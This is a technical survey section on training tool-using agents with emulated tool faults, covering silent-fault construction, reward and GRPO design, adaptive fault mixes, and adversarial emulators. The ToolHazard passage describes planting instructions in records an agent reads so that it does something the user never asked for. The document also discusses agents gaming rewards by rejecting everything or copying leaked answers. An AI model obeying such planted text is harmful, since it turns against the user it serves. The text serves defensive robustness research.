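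Warnings can also make an agent too suspicious. Sun and colleagues asked models to accept or reject 600 calculator results, half of them correct. After a warning, the smaller models rejected many correct results. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5's accuracy on this mixed set fell from 70% to 67% when it was given the disclaimer that had raised its score on wrong results from 46% to 81%. Zhu and colleagues used their warning only in runs with faults, so ToolMaze doesn't show how often the warning causes false alarms.

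### How to build a silent fault

The hybrid emulator described earlier computes the true response before changing it, as Tao and Yin's program does. Producing a silent fault then takes five steps.

1. **Choose a fact that matters.** Sun and colleagues point out that an error needs correcting only if it affects the task. A wrong amount changes the refund, while a wrong colour for the kettle does not.
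2. **Change one fact, with a cause in mind.** If the cause is a mix-up between orders, the false amount should come from a real order in the store. If it is an outdated copy, the amount should be one that was once correct.
3. **Carry the change through the response.** If `paid` becomes 38.00, a program should recompute the kettle's price and the tax to fit.
4. **Leave other sources alone.** The order database and the payment service keep separate records, so `get_payment` still returns 48.00.
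5. **Test the fault with two scripts.** One script believes every response and should end with the wrong refund. The other checks the payment record and should end with the right one.

The last step catches faults from which the agent would learn nothing. Tao and Yin ran a similar test on their 131 tasks. In 119 of them, the changed result clearly led to a different conclusion, and a script could recover the right answer from the original table in all 119. A developer would drop or repair the other 12 before training. The second script also shows that the fault is recoverable, at least by that route.

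The cause also determines how long the fault should last. A brief glitch disappears when the agent repeats the call, but a wrong entry in the order database does not. If every fault in training lasted for one call, the agent would learn to call each tool twice and use the second response. Dip and colleagues made some of ToolMaze's one-call faults last for two calls, so that the first repeat also returned the wrong value. A training set should vary the duration and include faults that the agent can detect only by checking a different source.

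### Why an improvised fault has no reliable label

To reward an agent for noticing that an emulator returned a slightly wrong amount, the correct amount has to be stored somewhere. Omitting the stored state would be simpler, but then "wrong" would have no definite meaning. If the emulator returns 38.00 and nothing else records what the customer paid, a later call to `get_payment` may return 38.00 to stay consistent with the conversation, or 48.00 because the customer mentioned it. Whether the agent was right to doubt the first amount would then depend on a response the emulator had not yet written.

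The label can also be wrong because the emulator makes accidental mistakes. Suppose the harness requests a fault in 10% of calls and the emulator produces one in 90% of those, while 2.2% of its other responses are wrong by accident. In 1,000 calls, the emulator would produce 90 intended faults and about 20 accidental ones. About 18% of the wrong responses would therefore be labeled "correct", and an agent that caught one of them would lose reward for a false alarm.

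A second model that labelled the responses afterwards would miss the same kinds of errors that Jeffries's verifiers miss, so the label has to come from comparing the response with the stored truth.

### When a check is worth its cost

A reliable label shows whether a response was wrong, but not whether the agent should have checked it. Let $p$ be the probability that the response is wrong, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong response, and $c$ the cost of a check. If the check finds an error with probability $d$, the expected loss without it is $pL$. With it, the expected loss is $c + (1-d)pL$. Checking therefore pays when

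$$c + (1-d)\,pL < pL, \quad\text{or}\quad p\,d\,L > c.$$

If a check always finds the error, $d = 1$ and the rule becomes $pL > c$, so the probability of an error times the loss must exceed the cost of the check.

In the refund example, an agent that acts on the wrong amount underpays the customer by 10 dollars. Suppose a call to `get_payment` costs 5 cents, including the delay, and always reveals the true amount. Checking is worthwhile if more than 0.5% of order records are wrong. If only 0.2% are wrong, the expected loss is 2 cents and the agent should accept the record. At the same error rate, the agent should check if it could lose 100 dollars on an espresso machine, because the expected loss would be 20 cents.

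The agent also has evidence from this particular order, since the customer asked for 48 dollars and the record shows 38.00. Suppose that 20 of the shop's 10,000 refunds have wrong records, all of which disagree with the customer's figure, and that customers misremember the amount in 5% of the other 9,980 cases, or 499 times. Then 20 of the 519 disagreements come from a wrong record, so the probability that this record is wrong rises from 0.2% to 3.9%. The expected loss is now 39 cents, and the agent should check.

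The agent also has to choose a check that can find the error. If half of all wrong records are brief glitches, repeating `get_order` has $d = 0.5$ and saves an expected 19 cents, which is still more than the 5 cents it costs. If the order database itself is wrong, $d = 0$ and repeating the call is useless. Tao and Yin's results illustrate the difference. On 24 tasks with public data, each tried twice, agents that received clean data on a second look answered correctly in 95 of 96 attempts. Half of the 96 were fresh retries and half were reviews of the first attempt. When the data on the second look was corrupted, all 96 attempts failed.

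### A reward that doesn't teach distrust

Suppose the developer gives the agent one point for each error it catches. The table compares four policies on the same 10,000 refunds, assuming an employee costs 2 dollars per case.

| Policy | Errors caught, out of 20 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every record | 0 | $200 |
| Check every record | 20 | $500 |
| Check when the customer's figure differs | 20 | $26 |
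| Reject every record and pass the case to an employee | 20 | $20,000 |

The last three policies earn the same reward. An agent that rejects everything gets the full reward without checking any amounts, and this policy is also the easiest to learn.

Clean controls, which are training tasks without a fault, give the agent something to lose by rejecting a correct response. They work only if the reward covers them. If it pays only for errors caught, every attempt at a clean task earns zero and the group teaches nothing. The developer should instead reward the correct final state in both clean and faulty tasks. An agent that rejects everything then loses the reward for nearly every refund, but one that checks everything still gets full marks. A small cost for each check separates the remaining policies:

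$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{final state correct}] - \lambda\, n_{\text{checks}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{c}{L}.$$

For the refund, $\lambda$ is 0.05/10, or 0.005. A needless check lowers the reward by 0.005, while a check that prevents a wrong refund raises it by 0.995. An agent that maximizes the expected reward checks when $p$ is above 0.5%, as the rule requires.

GRPO can distort this balance because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group. Suppose eight attempts at a clean task all succeed, but four include a check. The rewards are 0.995 with the check and 1 without it, so the standard deviation is 0.0025 and the advantages are −1 for checking and +1 for not checking. In a faulty task where the four attempts with a check succeed and the other four fail, the advantages are +1 and −1. The tiny penalty for a needless check therefore counts as much as a wrong refund.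 Training would favour checking only when more than half of the tasks had a fault, instead of more than 0.5%. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation restores the 0.5% threshold.

The agent also learns $p$ from the training tasks, so the developer has to weight them towards production rates, as with explicit faults.

Clean controls should sometimes look suspicious too. If customers in training contradict the record only when it is wrong, every disagreement indicates a fault, and the agent never learns that customers misremember. Some clean tasks should include a customer who asks for 58 dollars after paying 48, or a discount that explains an unusually low price. The emulator should also word true and false responses alike, so the agent can't identify faults by their style. None of the studies of silent faults described here trained an agent with a reward like this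 one, so the reward's effect on false alarms is unknown.

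## Fitting faults to the agent's observed weaknesses

A fixed mix of faults becomes less useful as the agent changes. Under GRPO, the refund agent learns nothing from timeouts once it handles them every time, or from wrong amounts while it still misses them all. A developer can reduce this waste by measuring which faults the agent handles and adjusting the mix between rounds of training.

### The adaptation loop

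1. **Run the agent on probe tasks.** Kaynar and colleagues ran each task once without a fault and once with every kind of fault that fits it. This design lets a developer set aside tasks that the agent fails even when the tools work.
2. **Label the failures.** A program compares the final state with the correct one and records whether the planned fault occurred, since an agent may never call the faulty tool. In Kraishan's trials, planned timeouts occurred 99% of the time, but planned removals of a tool took effect only 71% of the time.
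3. **Estimate the success rate for each kind of fault.** Only attempts in which the fault occurred should count. Suppose an agent completes 40% of tasks when a tool is missing and 90% when it never needs that tool. If the fault takes effect in 71% of trials, the success rate over all trials is 54.5%, which makes the agent look better than it is.
4. **Pass the result to the emulator.** This can be a table of success rates, a written summary of the weakness, or the failed attempt itself.
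5. **Generate new faults and check them.** *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026), which adapts training environments for navigation agents, keeps a new environment only if it falls in the range where the agent did badly. It targets one weakness per round so that it can trace any improvement to that weakness.
6. **Retrain the agent and measure again.** The new measurement needs fresh tasks, or the agent may score well by remembering the old ones.

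*Agent-World* (2026) ran this loop twice, with new tasks instead of new faults. A language model read the agent's failures and wrote guidelines for generating the next tasks. A 14-billion-parameter agent's score on the function-calling benchmark BFCL-V4 rose from 52.4% to 54.9% after one round and to 55.8% after two. *Agent-World* doesn't compare these rounds with equally long training on untargeted tasks, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

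### A profile of three faults

Suppose the developer tests the refund agent on eight tasks for each of three faults. To avoid concluding from zero successes that success is impossible, the developer adds one success and one failure to each count:

$$\hat{\mu}_f = \frac{k_f + 1}{n_f + 2},$$

where $k_f$ is the number of successes in $n_f$ attempts with fault $f$. The last two columns give two ways of dividing the next round's targeted tasks among the faults.

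| Fault | Successes out of 8 | Estimate, $\hat{\mu}_f$ | 95% interval for the true rate | Share by failure rate | Share by $\hat{\mu}_f(1-\hat{\mu}_f)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 7 | 80% | 53–98% | 13% | 32% |
| False confirmation | 4 | 50% | 22–78% | 31% | 50% |
| Wrong amount | 0 | 10% | 0–32% | 56% | 18% |

Allocating tasks in proportion to failure rate gives most of them to the wrong-amount fault. At a success rate of 10%, however, 43% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. The product $\hat{\mu}_f(1-\hat{\mu}_f)$ is largest at 50%, where nearly every group has both successes and failures to compare. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly advises favouring questions that a model solves 30 to 70% of the time.

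The developer should also keep some tasks from the ordinary mix. *DeliveryGym* (2026), a simulated city in which agents deliver orders, uses 70% targeted and 30% ordinary training groups. With the same proportions, 1,000 tasks would include 224 with timeouts, 350 with false confirmations, 126 with wrong amounts, and 300 from the ordinary mix. Whenever these proportions change, the developer has to recalculate any weights that correct for production fault rates.

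Eight attempts are far too few for confident decisions. Zero successes with wrong amounts is consistent with a true success rate of 0%, at which every group is wasted, and with one of 32%, at which about 95% of groups contain a useful comparison. Published profiles can rest on nearly as few attempts. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents with injected faults, uses ten runs per fault, so a score of five out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 24 to 76%. Narrowing that interval to about ten percentage points on either side takes roughly 100 attempts per fault.

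### What the emulator receives

| Information | Example from the refund shop | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates | False confirmation: 4 of 8 | A program can compute them | They don't show why the agent fails |
| Written summary | The agent reports a refund as complete without checking the balance | The emulator can create new situations with the same weakness | The summary may be wrong |
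| Exact failed call | The conversation and the call `issue_refund(8814, 48.00)` | The practice matches a mistake the agent has just made | It covers only mistakes that have occurred |

Success rates are enough to decide how hard a fault should be. *AutoGym* (2026), which generates training environments, makes tasks easier where the agent succeeds less than 30% of the time and harder where it succeeds more than 80%. For the refund agent, an easier fault might be a wrong amount of 4.80 instead of 38.00. *AutoGym* separately checks for scoring mistakes, which would otherwise look like weaknesses of the agent.

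A written summary is more useful when the same weakness can appear in many forms. In *TRACE*, Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) had a language model list skills that an agent seemed to lack and mark where each was missing. They kept a skill only if it was missing at least 20 percentage points more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, and in at least 10% of all failures. If the refund agent skips the balance check in 60% of its failures and 15% of its successes, the gap is 45 points and the skill stays on the list. The labels were fairly stable across ten repeated analyses, with three skills appearing every time and a fourth appearing eight times.

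Kang and colleagues then generated a training environment for each skill. On the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench, their agent's score rose from 32.9% to 48.2%, compared with 38.4% after training in general-purpose synthetic environments. The full system also combined four separately trained add-ons to the model, so targeting may not account for the whole difference. With one add-on trained on one skill, the agent scored 40.3%, or about three more tasks out of 164 than after training in the general-purpose environments.

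An agent's exact failed attempt gives the most detail about its weaknesses. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) uses such attempts to train agents that operate graphical interfaces. A model uses lessons from neighbouring attempts to look for the step where an attempt went wrong. The system then restores that step and lets an agent continue from there with advice. Fission-GRPO applies a similar idea to tool calls.

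### Fission-GRPO in three stages

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, wanted to teach small models to recover after a failed tool call. They observed that these models often repeat an invalid call until the conversation breaks down. Each of their 630 training examples pairs a conversation so far with the correct next action. The training needs no live tools, because a program compares the agent's calls with the correct ones.

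**Stage 1 is ordinary GRPO.** The agent makes eight attempts at an example and receives a reward for valid format, correct content and suitable length. The score for content is

$$R_{\text{corr}} = 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{right function}] + 0.5 \cdot \text{average match of the arguments}.$$

Suppose the correct call is `issue_refund(8841, 48.00)` and the agent writes `issue_refund(8814, 48.00)`. The function and the amount are right. If the order number counts as a complete mismatch, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

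**Stage 2 turns failures into new examples.** The filter selects every attempt with an invalid format or a content score below 1, so the call with the wrong order number counts as a failure. A program writes a standard error message if the format is invalid, and a language model called the Error Simulator writes the message if the content is wrong. The Error Simulator is Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on about 2,000 examples from error logs, with messages written by Claude Sonnet 4. It receives the tool descriptions, the conversation, the failed call and the correct call, and writes an error of one or two sentences. The system appends the failed call and the error to the conversation and stores the result in a buffer.

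Stage 3 gives the agent more attempts at recovery. Once the buffer holds enough examples, the system takes the newest first (last in, first out), because newer failures are closer to what the current agent would do. The agent then makes a new group of attempts from each failed conversation. If all eight original attempts failed but three of eight new attempts succeed once the agent has seen the error message, GRPO can reinforce those successes.

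The Error Simulator explains mistakes the agent made. It doesn't generate outside faults such as outages, rate limits or wrong data. The method therefore adapts to the agent's failures, but it isn't an adversarial emulator.

The Error Simulator can still return an error where a real tool would not. If the agent calls `issue_refund(8841, 38.00)`, a real shop accepts the partial refund, but the Error Simulator has to produce an error because the call differs from the correct one. The prompt instructs it to describe missing validation even when the call is a plausible alternative to the correct one. The agent therefore practises correcting mistakes after an error message, which a real tool might not return.

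### The gains and their limits

The main test was the multi-turn part of BFCL v4. One version of Fission-GRPO replaced the Error Simulator with a fixed message containing only a reminder for the agent to check its format, function name and parameters. The scores are percentages of tasks completed.

| Agent | GRPO | Fission-GRPO, fixed message | Fission-GRPO, simulated messages |
|---|---|---|---|
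| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.12 | 17.75 | 20.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.38 | 37.25 | 40.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.75 | 44.00 | 46.75 |

For Qwen3-8B, retrying from failed conversations with a fixed message added 1.25 points, and the simulated messages added another 2.75. The rate of recovery after an error rose by 5.7 points on average, while success without any error rose by 1.75, so most of the improvement came from recovery. The total gain of four points is about 32 tasks out of 800. The lead is smaller, about 15 tasks, over Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO with no special training on recovery, which scored 44.88%.

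Fission-GRPO also uses more updates than ordinary GRPO, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared the two with the same number of updates and the same compute per update. Fission-GRPO scored 46.12% and GRPO 43.75% with 312 updates, and 46.75% and 41.75% with 432. Extra training therefore doesn't explain the lead, though the gap is larger at 432 updates mostly because GRPO scored lower there than at 312.

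The results on TAU-Bench and its successor τ²-Bench were less consistent. On the retail part of TAU-Bench, Qwen3-4B scored 20.0% with GRPO and 37.4% with Fission-GRPO, but on the retail part of τ²-Bench it improved only from 27.2% to 29.0%. Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.5% on the retail part of τ²-Bench with either method. Across three model sizes and five parts of the two benchmarks, Fission-GRPO had the best score in nine of 15 cases. Dr.GRPO did better than Fission-GRPO with Qwen3-8B on the retail and airline parts of τ²-Bench.

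### Target leakage

Because the Error Simulator is given the correct call, its messages may reveal the answer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues instructed it to avoid this and had two people rate 100 messages. The raters judged 96% to be strictly non-leaking, with substantial agreement. A language model gave similar ratings to messages for tools from domains the simulator was not trained on.

However, one of the paper's examples of a non-revealing message is "parameter status expects value OPEN". If the agent sent a different status, this message gives it the correct value. If the raters used the same standard, the 96% could include many messages that contain the answer.

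When a tool accepts only one value, it is fair to reply that real error messages often name the expected value too. But if `status` can be `OPEN`, `CLOSED` or `PENDING`, a real service could list all three but could not identify which one the customer wanted.

The distinction depends on what information the tool has. Let $y^*$ be the correct call, $d$ the tool's documentation, $s$ the data and program state available to the tool, and $a$ the agent's call. A real tool writes its response $o$ from $d$, $s$ and $a$ alone, so

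$$I(o; y^* \mid d, s, a) = 0.$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much the response reveals about the correct call beyond what the documentation, state and agent's call already reveal. A simulator that sees $y^*$ can make $I$ positive. For `issue_refund(8814, 48.00)`, a shop that checks refunds against payments could return an error showing that only 31.50 was paid for order 8814. The agent would then have to notice that it had swapped two digits. The error "expected order 8841" would instead give the agent the correct order number, so it wouldn't have to find the mistake itself.

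The Fission-GRPO results can't show how much leakage contributed, because the fixed message contains no diagnosis or answer, while the simulated messages may contain both. Training a second simulator that never sees the correct call would allow a more informative comparison.

Research on hints, a related kind of help, suggests that leakage can make an agent look better than it is. In *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of a model hints from successful attempts and trained another copy, without hints, to match it. On the retail part of τ²-Bench, the copy with hints could extract an answer without making the calls needed to update the database. In ALFWorld, a text-based world of household tasks, it could copy the final action without the steps before it. For two of the three models tested in ALFWorld,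 the more the hints raised the first copy's success, the worse the second copy tended to do after training. These hints were not tool responses, but an agent could copy a value from an error message in much the same way.

Instructing a model to keep the answer secret is unreliable. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that telling a model never to mention its hints did not work. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses a stricter prompt, which forbids specific numbers and code in hints and requires the model to give no hint if it cannot comply. For tool responses, the simplest protection is to withhold the correct call from the emulator, as the hybrid design described earlier does. If the emulator needs the correct call, a program can reject any message containing a value from that call that the real tool could not have supplied.

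### Adding help to tool responses

*SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also changes what the agent sees after a tool call based on its recent failures. Its tools are program code, and their real output stays unchanged. After each round of training, fixed rules label every turn with its outcome, such as a missing call or a wrong final state. The system then adds short, prewritten hints for the most common problems to the tool responses in the next round.

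The hints describe how to recover from a type of error and never contain the correct call. Hu and colleagues show that, with $|\mathcal{L}|$ possible combinations of hints, one round can reveal at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{L}|$ extra bits about the answer. With 16 combinations, the limit is four bits. This limits leakage but, as they acknowledge, doesn't rule it out.

SEAL also gives more weight in training to attempts whose failures are easy to diagnose. With Qwen2.5-7B and no hints during the test, it scored 40.25% on 400 multi-turn tasks from BFCL V3, compared with 30.75% for ordinary GRPO. The comparison used one training run per method, and some hints stayed the same throughout, so adaptation accounts for only part of the difference.

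SEAL makes responses more helpful where the agent is weak, while a fault emulator would make them more difficult. *DeliveryGym* comes closer to fitting faults in the environment to the agent's weaknesses. If its agent repeatedly tries to drive through a blocked street, the system generates more blocked streets with a usable detour. But it creates them with a program that samples settings for a simulated city, not with an emulator that writes tool responses.

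A developer who adapts faults to an agent's weaknesses should compare the result with a fixed mix, and the one in *Agent-Reflex* (2026) is a reasonable model. *Agent-Reflex* collected 177,700 tool responses from agents on nine benchmarks, sorted the 24,510 errors among them into eight families, and injected the families in equal proportions. Neither Fission-GRPO nor SEAL injects outside faults, so their results don't show whether an adapted mix would be better than this fixed one.

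### How adaptation goes wrong

**Noisy counts.** Suppose the refund agent trains on the new mix and then succeeds in 5 of 8 tasks with timeouts, 7 of 8 with false confirmations and 2 of 8 with wrong amounts. Its timeout score was 7 before, but an agent whose true success rate stayed at 80% would score 5 or lower about 20% of the time. If the developer recalculates the shares from these counts alone, timeouts rise from 32% to 39% of targeted tasks because of a drop that may be due to chance.

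Hu and colleagues reduce this problem in two ways when they weight failures. They give proportionally less influence to a label that appears fewer than 32 times, and they set each new weight to 75% of the old one plus 25% of the latest estimate. In the refund example, the second rule alone would raise the share of timeouts only to 34%. *AutoGym* also limits how far its settings can move in one round, to keep them from swinging back and forth.

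Smoothing can leave the profile out of date, because it keeps old information in use after the agent has changed. *DeliveryGym* updates its profile after every 200 training attempts. In Fission-GRPO, performance remained stable when corrections were moderately frequent and fell when they were rare, especially on tasks with missing parameters or long contexts. Outdated information may partly explain the drop, but less frequent corrections also meant fewer corrections in total.

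A developer could instead train the emulator alongside the agent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated text environments, warns that training an agent and simulator together may be unstable and that evidence beyond web agents is rare.

An agent may forget how to handle timeouts if they disappear from the mix once it has mastered them. The 30% of ordinary tasks in *DeliveryGym*'s mix provides some protection, as does Fission-GRPO's alternation between ordinary examples and corrections. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, 2026) keeps earlier versions of the agent instead. A language model writes both the agents and their environments as code, and the final agent is a mixture of versions chosen to do well against all the environments so far. For a large neural network, replaying old faults usually takes fewer computing resources than keeping several copies. The probe tasks should continue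 to include faults the agent has mastered, since otherwise forgetting won't show up in the profile.

A weakness label can describe the symptom instead of the cause. Suppose the refund agent pays 38.00 because `get_order` returned the wrong amount. The mistake becomes visible at `issue_refund`, so a summary might describe the weakness as "sends wrong refund amounts". The emulator would then generate more errors from `issue_refund`, although the agent's real weakness is never questioning the order record. *ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark of recovery from tool errors, includes a harder level for such cases, because agents often miss early errors and carry them into later rounds.

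A human annotator agreed with 57 of the 60 SEAL labels checked, but even an accurate label, such as "wrong final state", may not identify the cause of a failure. Comparing failures with successes, as Kang and colleagues do, helps to remove irrelevant behaviour, but it can still select a consequence of the failure, such as apologising to the customer, rather than its cause.

A more direct test changes the suspected decision and checks whether the attempt then succeeds. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), which trains models to command robots, looks for an earlier decision behind a failure, restores the simulator to that point and runs the proposed repair. In the refund shop, the harness can restore the stored state to just after `get_order` returned 38.00, insert a call to `get_payment`, and let the agent continue. If the agent now usually refunds 48.00, the missing check is a good target for the next round.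 If it sees both amounts and still refunds 38.00, the next faults should have it practice choosing between sources that disagree.

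## Instructed and trained adversarial emulators

A profile of the agent's weaknesses shows which faults the agent should practise handling, but the emulator still has to choose and write a fault for each task. A developer can instruct an ordinary tool emulator to make the task harder, or train the emulator with a reward that depends on how the agent does. Instructing the emulator takes little effort and works immediately, while training lets it learn from the agent's results. If the reward is badly chosen, though, the emulator learns to write faults that teach the agent nothing.

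### What an instruction can do

An adversarial instruction replaces the fault instruction $z$ in the emulator's prompt. It can let the emulator choose the fault, for example by asking for a plausible response that a careless agent would mishandle but a careful one could still handle. The developer can include the agent's latest profile and rewrite the instruction between tasks. This works even with commercial models whose weights the developer cannot change.

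The main cost is running the emulator model. A small model can write a convincing timeout, but choosing a response that matters to the task requires predicting the agent's likely next steps. A larger model is better suited to this, and the developer pays for it on every call throughout training.

An emulator that picks which faults to generate will probably repeat the same few. A language model writes what is likely given its prompt, and its training text presumably contains many more timeouts and server errors than confirmations of refunds that never happened. The prompt is also nearly the same for every task, and it doesn't include the emulator's earlier faults or how the agent handled them unless the developer adds a record.

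None of the studies described here measures this repetition, but a rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose the emulator writes an explicit error in 90% of tasks, a wrong value in 9% and a false confirmation in 1%. In 100 tasks, the agent would meet one false confirmation on average, with a 37% chance of meeting none.

Raising the emulator's temperature makes its faults somewhat more varied, but it also produces more malformed and implausible responses. A better way to vary the faults is to have a program draw the kind of fault from a list and let the emulator fill in the details. The agent then encounters every kind of fault on the list, but none that the developer didn't think of.

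### ToolHazard's instructed adversary

*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses instructed models to generate environments for security training. It addresses malicious content, which is text that an attacker has planted in a record or message to make the agent do something the user did not ask for. A tool that returns such text is working correctly, so this is not a fault in the sense used here, but the same way of generating environments would suit silent faults.

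A language model infers from sample tasks what kind of service they require, what records it keeps and what rules it follows, then writes the service as code. One agent tries out the tools while another checks the results against the rules, and the system discards environments that score too low. Next, an instructed attacker finds a text field that an agent will read during an ordinary task and plants instructions there. The code then returns the altered record whenever the agent requests it. Generated functions check the final state to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it also followed the planted instructions.

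Because the adversary acts before the episode starts, its changes cannot become inconsistent partway through, and every attempt in a GRPO group can start from the same altered record. The developer also pays for each attack only once. Mou and colleagues report average costs of 59 cents per environment (mostly for checking it), 3 cents per task and 5 cents per attack. They generated 1,800 candidate attacks for their training set and kept 1,040, so at these rates each usable attack cost about 9 cents, plus a share of the environment and task costs.

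The agents were then trained with a reward that adds credit for completing the user's task and subtracts credit for completing the planted one, so an agent that refuses to do anything earns nothing. The most useful test used three attack strategies that one version of the agent had not encountered in training.

| Qwen3-8B | User's tasks completed (%) | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.57 | 37.19 |
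| Trained without attacks | 71.98 | 28.75 |
| Trained on three other strategies | 73.31 | 26.92 |
| Trained on all six strategies | 74.59 | 25.45 |

Training with the adversary reduced successful attacks by 10.3 points when the test used strategies left out of training, but ordinary training without any attacks reduced them by 8.4 points. The adversary itself therefore contributed less than two points. It contributed much more on AgentDojo, an independent benchmark, where attacks succeeded 27.08% of the time after training without attacks and 18.34% after training with all six strategies. The effect may be larger there because AgentDojo uses at least one strategy that the training also covered.

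Mou and colleagues chose all six strategies in advance and acknowledge that their system does not discover new ones. GPT-5 would have looked almost immune if they had tested only a strategy common in earlier benchmarks, which succeeded 1.2% of the time. The other five succeeded against it 33 to 59% of the time.

### Three rewards for an emulator

To train an adversarial emulator, the developer lets it write a fault, has the agent attempt the task several times, and turns the results into a reward for the emulator. Training then makes well-rewarded faults more likely. Let $\mu$ be the agent's success rate with a given fault and $\nu$ the success rate of a reference agent, such as a stronger model, with the same fault. Three possible rewards are

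$$R_{\text{min}} = -\mu, \qquad R_{\text{target}} = e^{-\beta(\mu-\alpha)^2}, \qquad R_{\text{regret}} = \nu - \mu.$$

$R_{\text{min}}$ is highest when the agent always fails. $R_{\text{target}}$ is highest when the agent succeeds at a chosen rate $\alpha$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the agent's success rate moves away from $\alpha$. $R_{\text{regret}}$ is highest when the agent fails where the reference agent succeeds. Strictly, regret compares the agent with the best possible policy, but nobody knows that policy for most tool tasks, so a reference agent replaces it.

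The table applies all three to the refund shop, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and an illustrative $\beta$ of 10. A different $\beta$ would change the target rewards but not their order.

| Fault | Agent, $\mu$ | Reference, $\nu$ | $R_{\text{min}}$ | $R_{\text{target}}$ | $R_{\text{regret}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One timeout before the refund | 0.95 | 1.0 | −0.95 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| False confirmation | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.40 | **0.90** | **0.50** |
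| `issue_refund` times out on every call | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0.08 | 0 |

Rewarding an emulator for minimising the agent's return favours the permanent outage, where no agent can succeed and no GRPO group provides a training signal. The other two rewards favour the false confirmation, which the agent sometimes handles and could clearly handle more often.

The target rate and regret agree here, but they can differ sharply. Suppose the payment service fails permanently in a random half of all attempts. Both agents then succeed half the time, entirely by luck, so the target reward is at its maximum of 1.00 while regret is 0. The problem gets worse as training continues. When the agent learns to handle false confirmations 95% of the time, the target reward for false confirmations drops from 0.90 to 0.13. The random outage still gets 1.00 because practice can't improve the agent's success rate, so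 the emulator would gradually shift towards producing random outages.

Regret has the opposite weakness. Suppose the reference agent catches a wrong amount 90% of the time and the trained agent never does. Regret is then 0.90, higher than for any fault in the table, even though every group is empty. The target reward is only 0.08. A developer could combine the two by ranking faults by regret and dropping any that the trained agent never handles.

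The reference agent should see only what the trained agent sees. Suppose a refund times out, the balance check is also down, and the refund went through in half of all such cases. The trained agent can only guess whether to repeat the refund, so it succeeds half the time. A reference agent with access to the true ledger always succeeds, so the regret is 0.5 however good the trained agent is.

If the reference is too weak to ever catch the wrong amount, and the agent being trained never catches it either, the measured regret is 0 and the emulator stops generating a fault that a better agent could have handled.

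Regret also requires more tool calls than a reward based on $\mu$. GRPO already samples several attempts at each task, and those attempts provide an estimate of $\mu$. Regret needs additional attempts by the reference agent. With 1,000 faults, eight attempts per fault and six calls per attempt, that adds 48,000 tool calls.

These rewards can only strengthen faults that the emulator already writes occasionally. If it never writes a false confirmation, for example, no reward will make it start. Reward training therefore still needs a varied list of faults at the start.

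### GenEnv and the target success rate

In *GenEnv*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent and a simulator together, with a target success rate of 0.5. Both started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The simulator writes tasks rather than tool responses, turning an existing training task into several variations, each with its own prompt, tool descriptions, goal and scoring rule. GenEnv therefore provides evidence about using a reward to adjust difficulty, but little evidence about emulated faults.

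Training runs for ten epochs, with two updates in each.

1. **The agent's update.** The agent attempts the new tasks. For a structured tool call it earns 1 if the call matches the target exactly and 0 otherwise, and for free text it earns a similarity score between 0 and 1. GRPO then updates its weights.
2. **The simulator's update.** For each batch of $n$ variations with $k$ successes, the system computes $\hat{p} = k/n$ and the reward $R_{\text{env}} = e^{-\beta(\hat{p}-0.5)^2}$. A difficulty filter discards every batch in which $\hat{p}$ is more than 0.1 away from 0.5. The simulator then trains on the tasks that remain, each weighted in proportion to $e^{R_{\text{env}}}$, with a penalty that keeps it close to its original version.

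The filter probably affects training more than the reward's bell shape does. *GenEnv* gives no value for $\beta$, but if it is 10, every batch that passes the filter has a reward between 0.90 and 1, so the weights differ by at most 10%. In the refund example, if the emulator wrote the three faults in the table equally often, these weights alone would give the false confirmation only 53% of the next update and the permanent outage 23%. The filter removes the outage and the single timeout.

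Small batches make the filter unreliable. With four variations, only a batch with exactly two successes passes. A kind of task that the agent handles 50% of the time would pass in 38% of batches, but one that it handles 80% of the time would still pass in 15%. Guo and colleagues prove that the reward ranks kinds of task correctly given enough attempts, but their bound is loose. It guarantees a less than 5% chance of misranking the single timeout and the false confirmation only after about 160 attempts at each. With eight attempts at each, the reward would already rank the false confirmation higher 93% of the time.

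### The argument for a success rate of one half

Guo and colleagues justify the target with a short proof about a simpler algorithm than GRPO. Each attempt has a reward $r$ of 1 or 0 and changes the agent's weights in proportion to

$$g = (r - p)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a),$$

where $p$ is the probability of success and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$ is the direction that makes the attempt's actions more likely. The proof assumes that the average squared length of this gradient lies between two positive constants, $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$, for successes and failures alike. Since $(r-p)^2$ has an average of $p(1-p)$, it follows that

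$$c_{\min}\,p(1-p) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2 \;\le\; c_{\max}\,p(1-p).$$

As in the earlier allocation of practice tasks, the product peaks at $p = 0.5$, so tasks that the agent completes half the time should produce the strongest updates.

The assumption applies to each kind of task separately, so the conclusion, which compares different kinds, holds only if the constants are similar across all of them. If the squared length of the gradients were three times as large for one kind of task as for another, the first could produce stronger updates at a success rate of 0.9 than the second would at 0.5.

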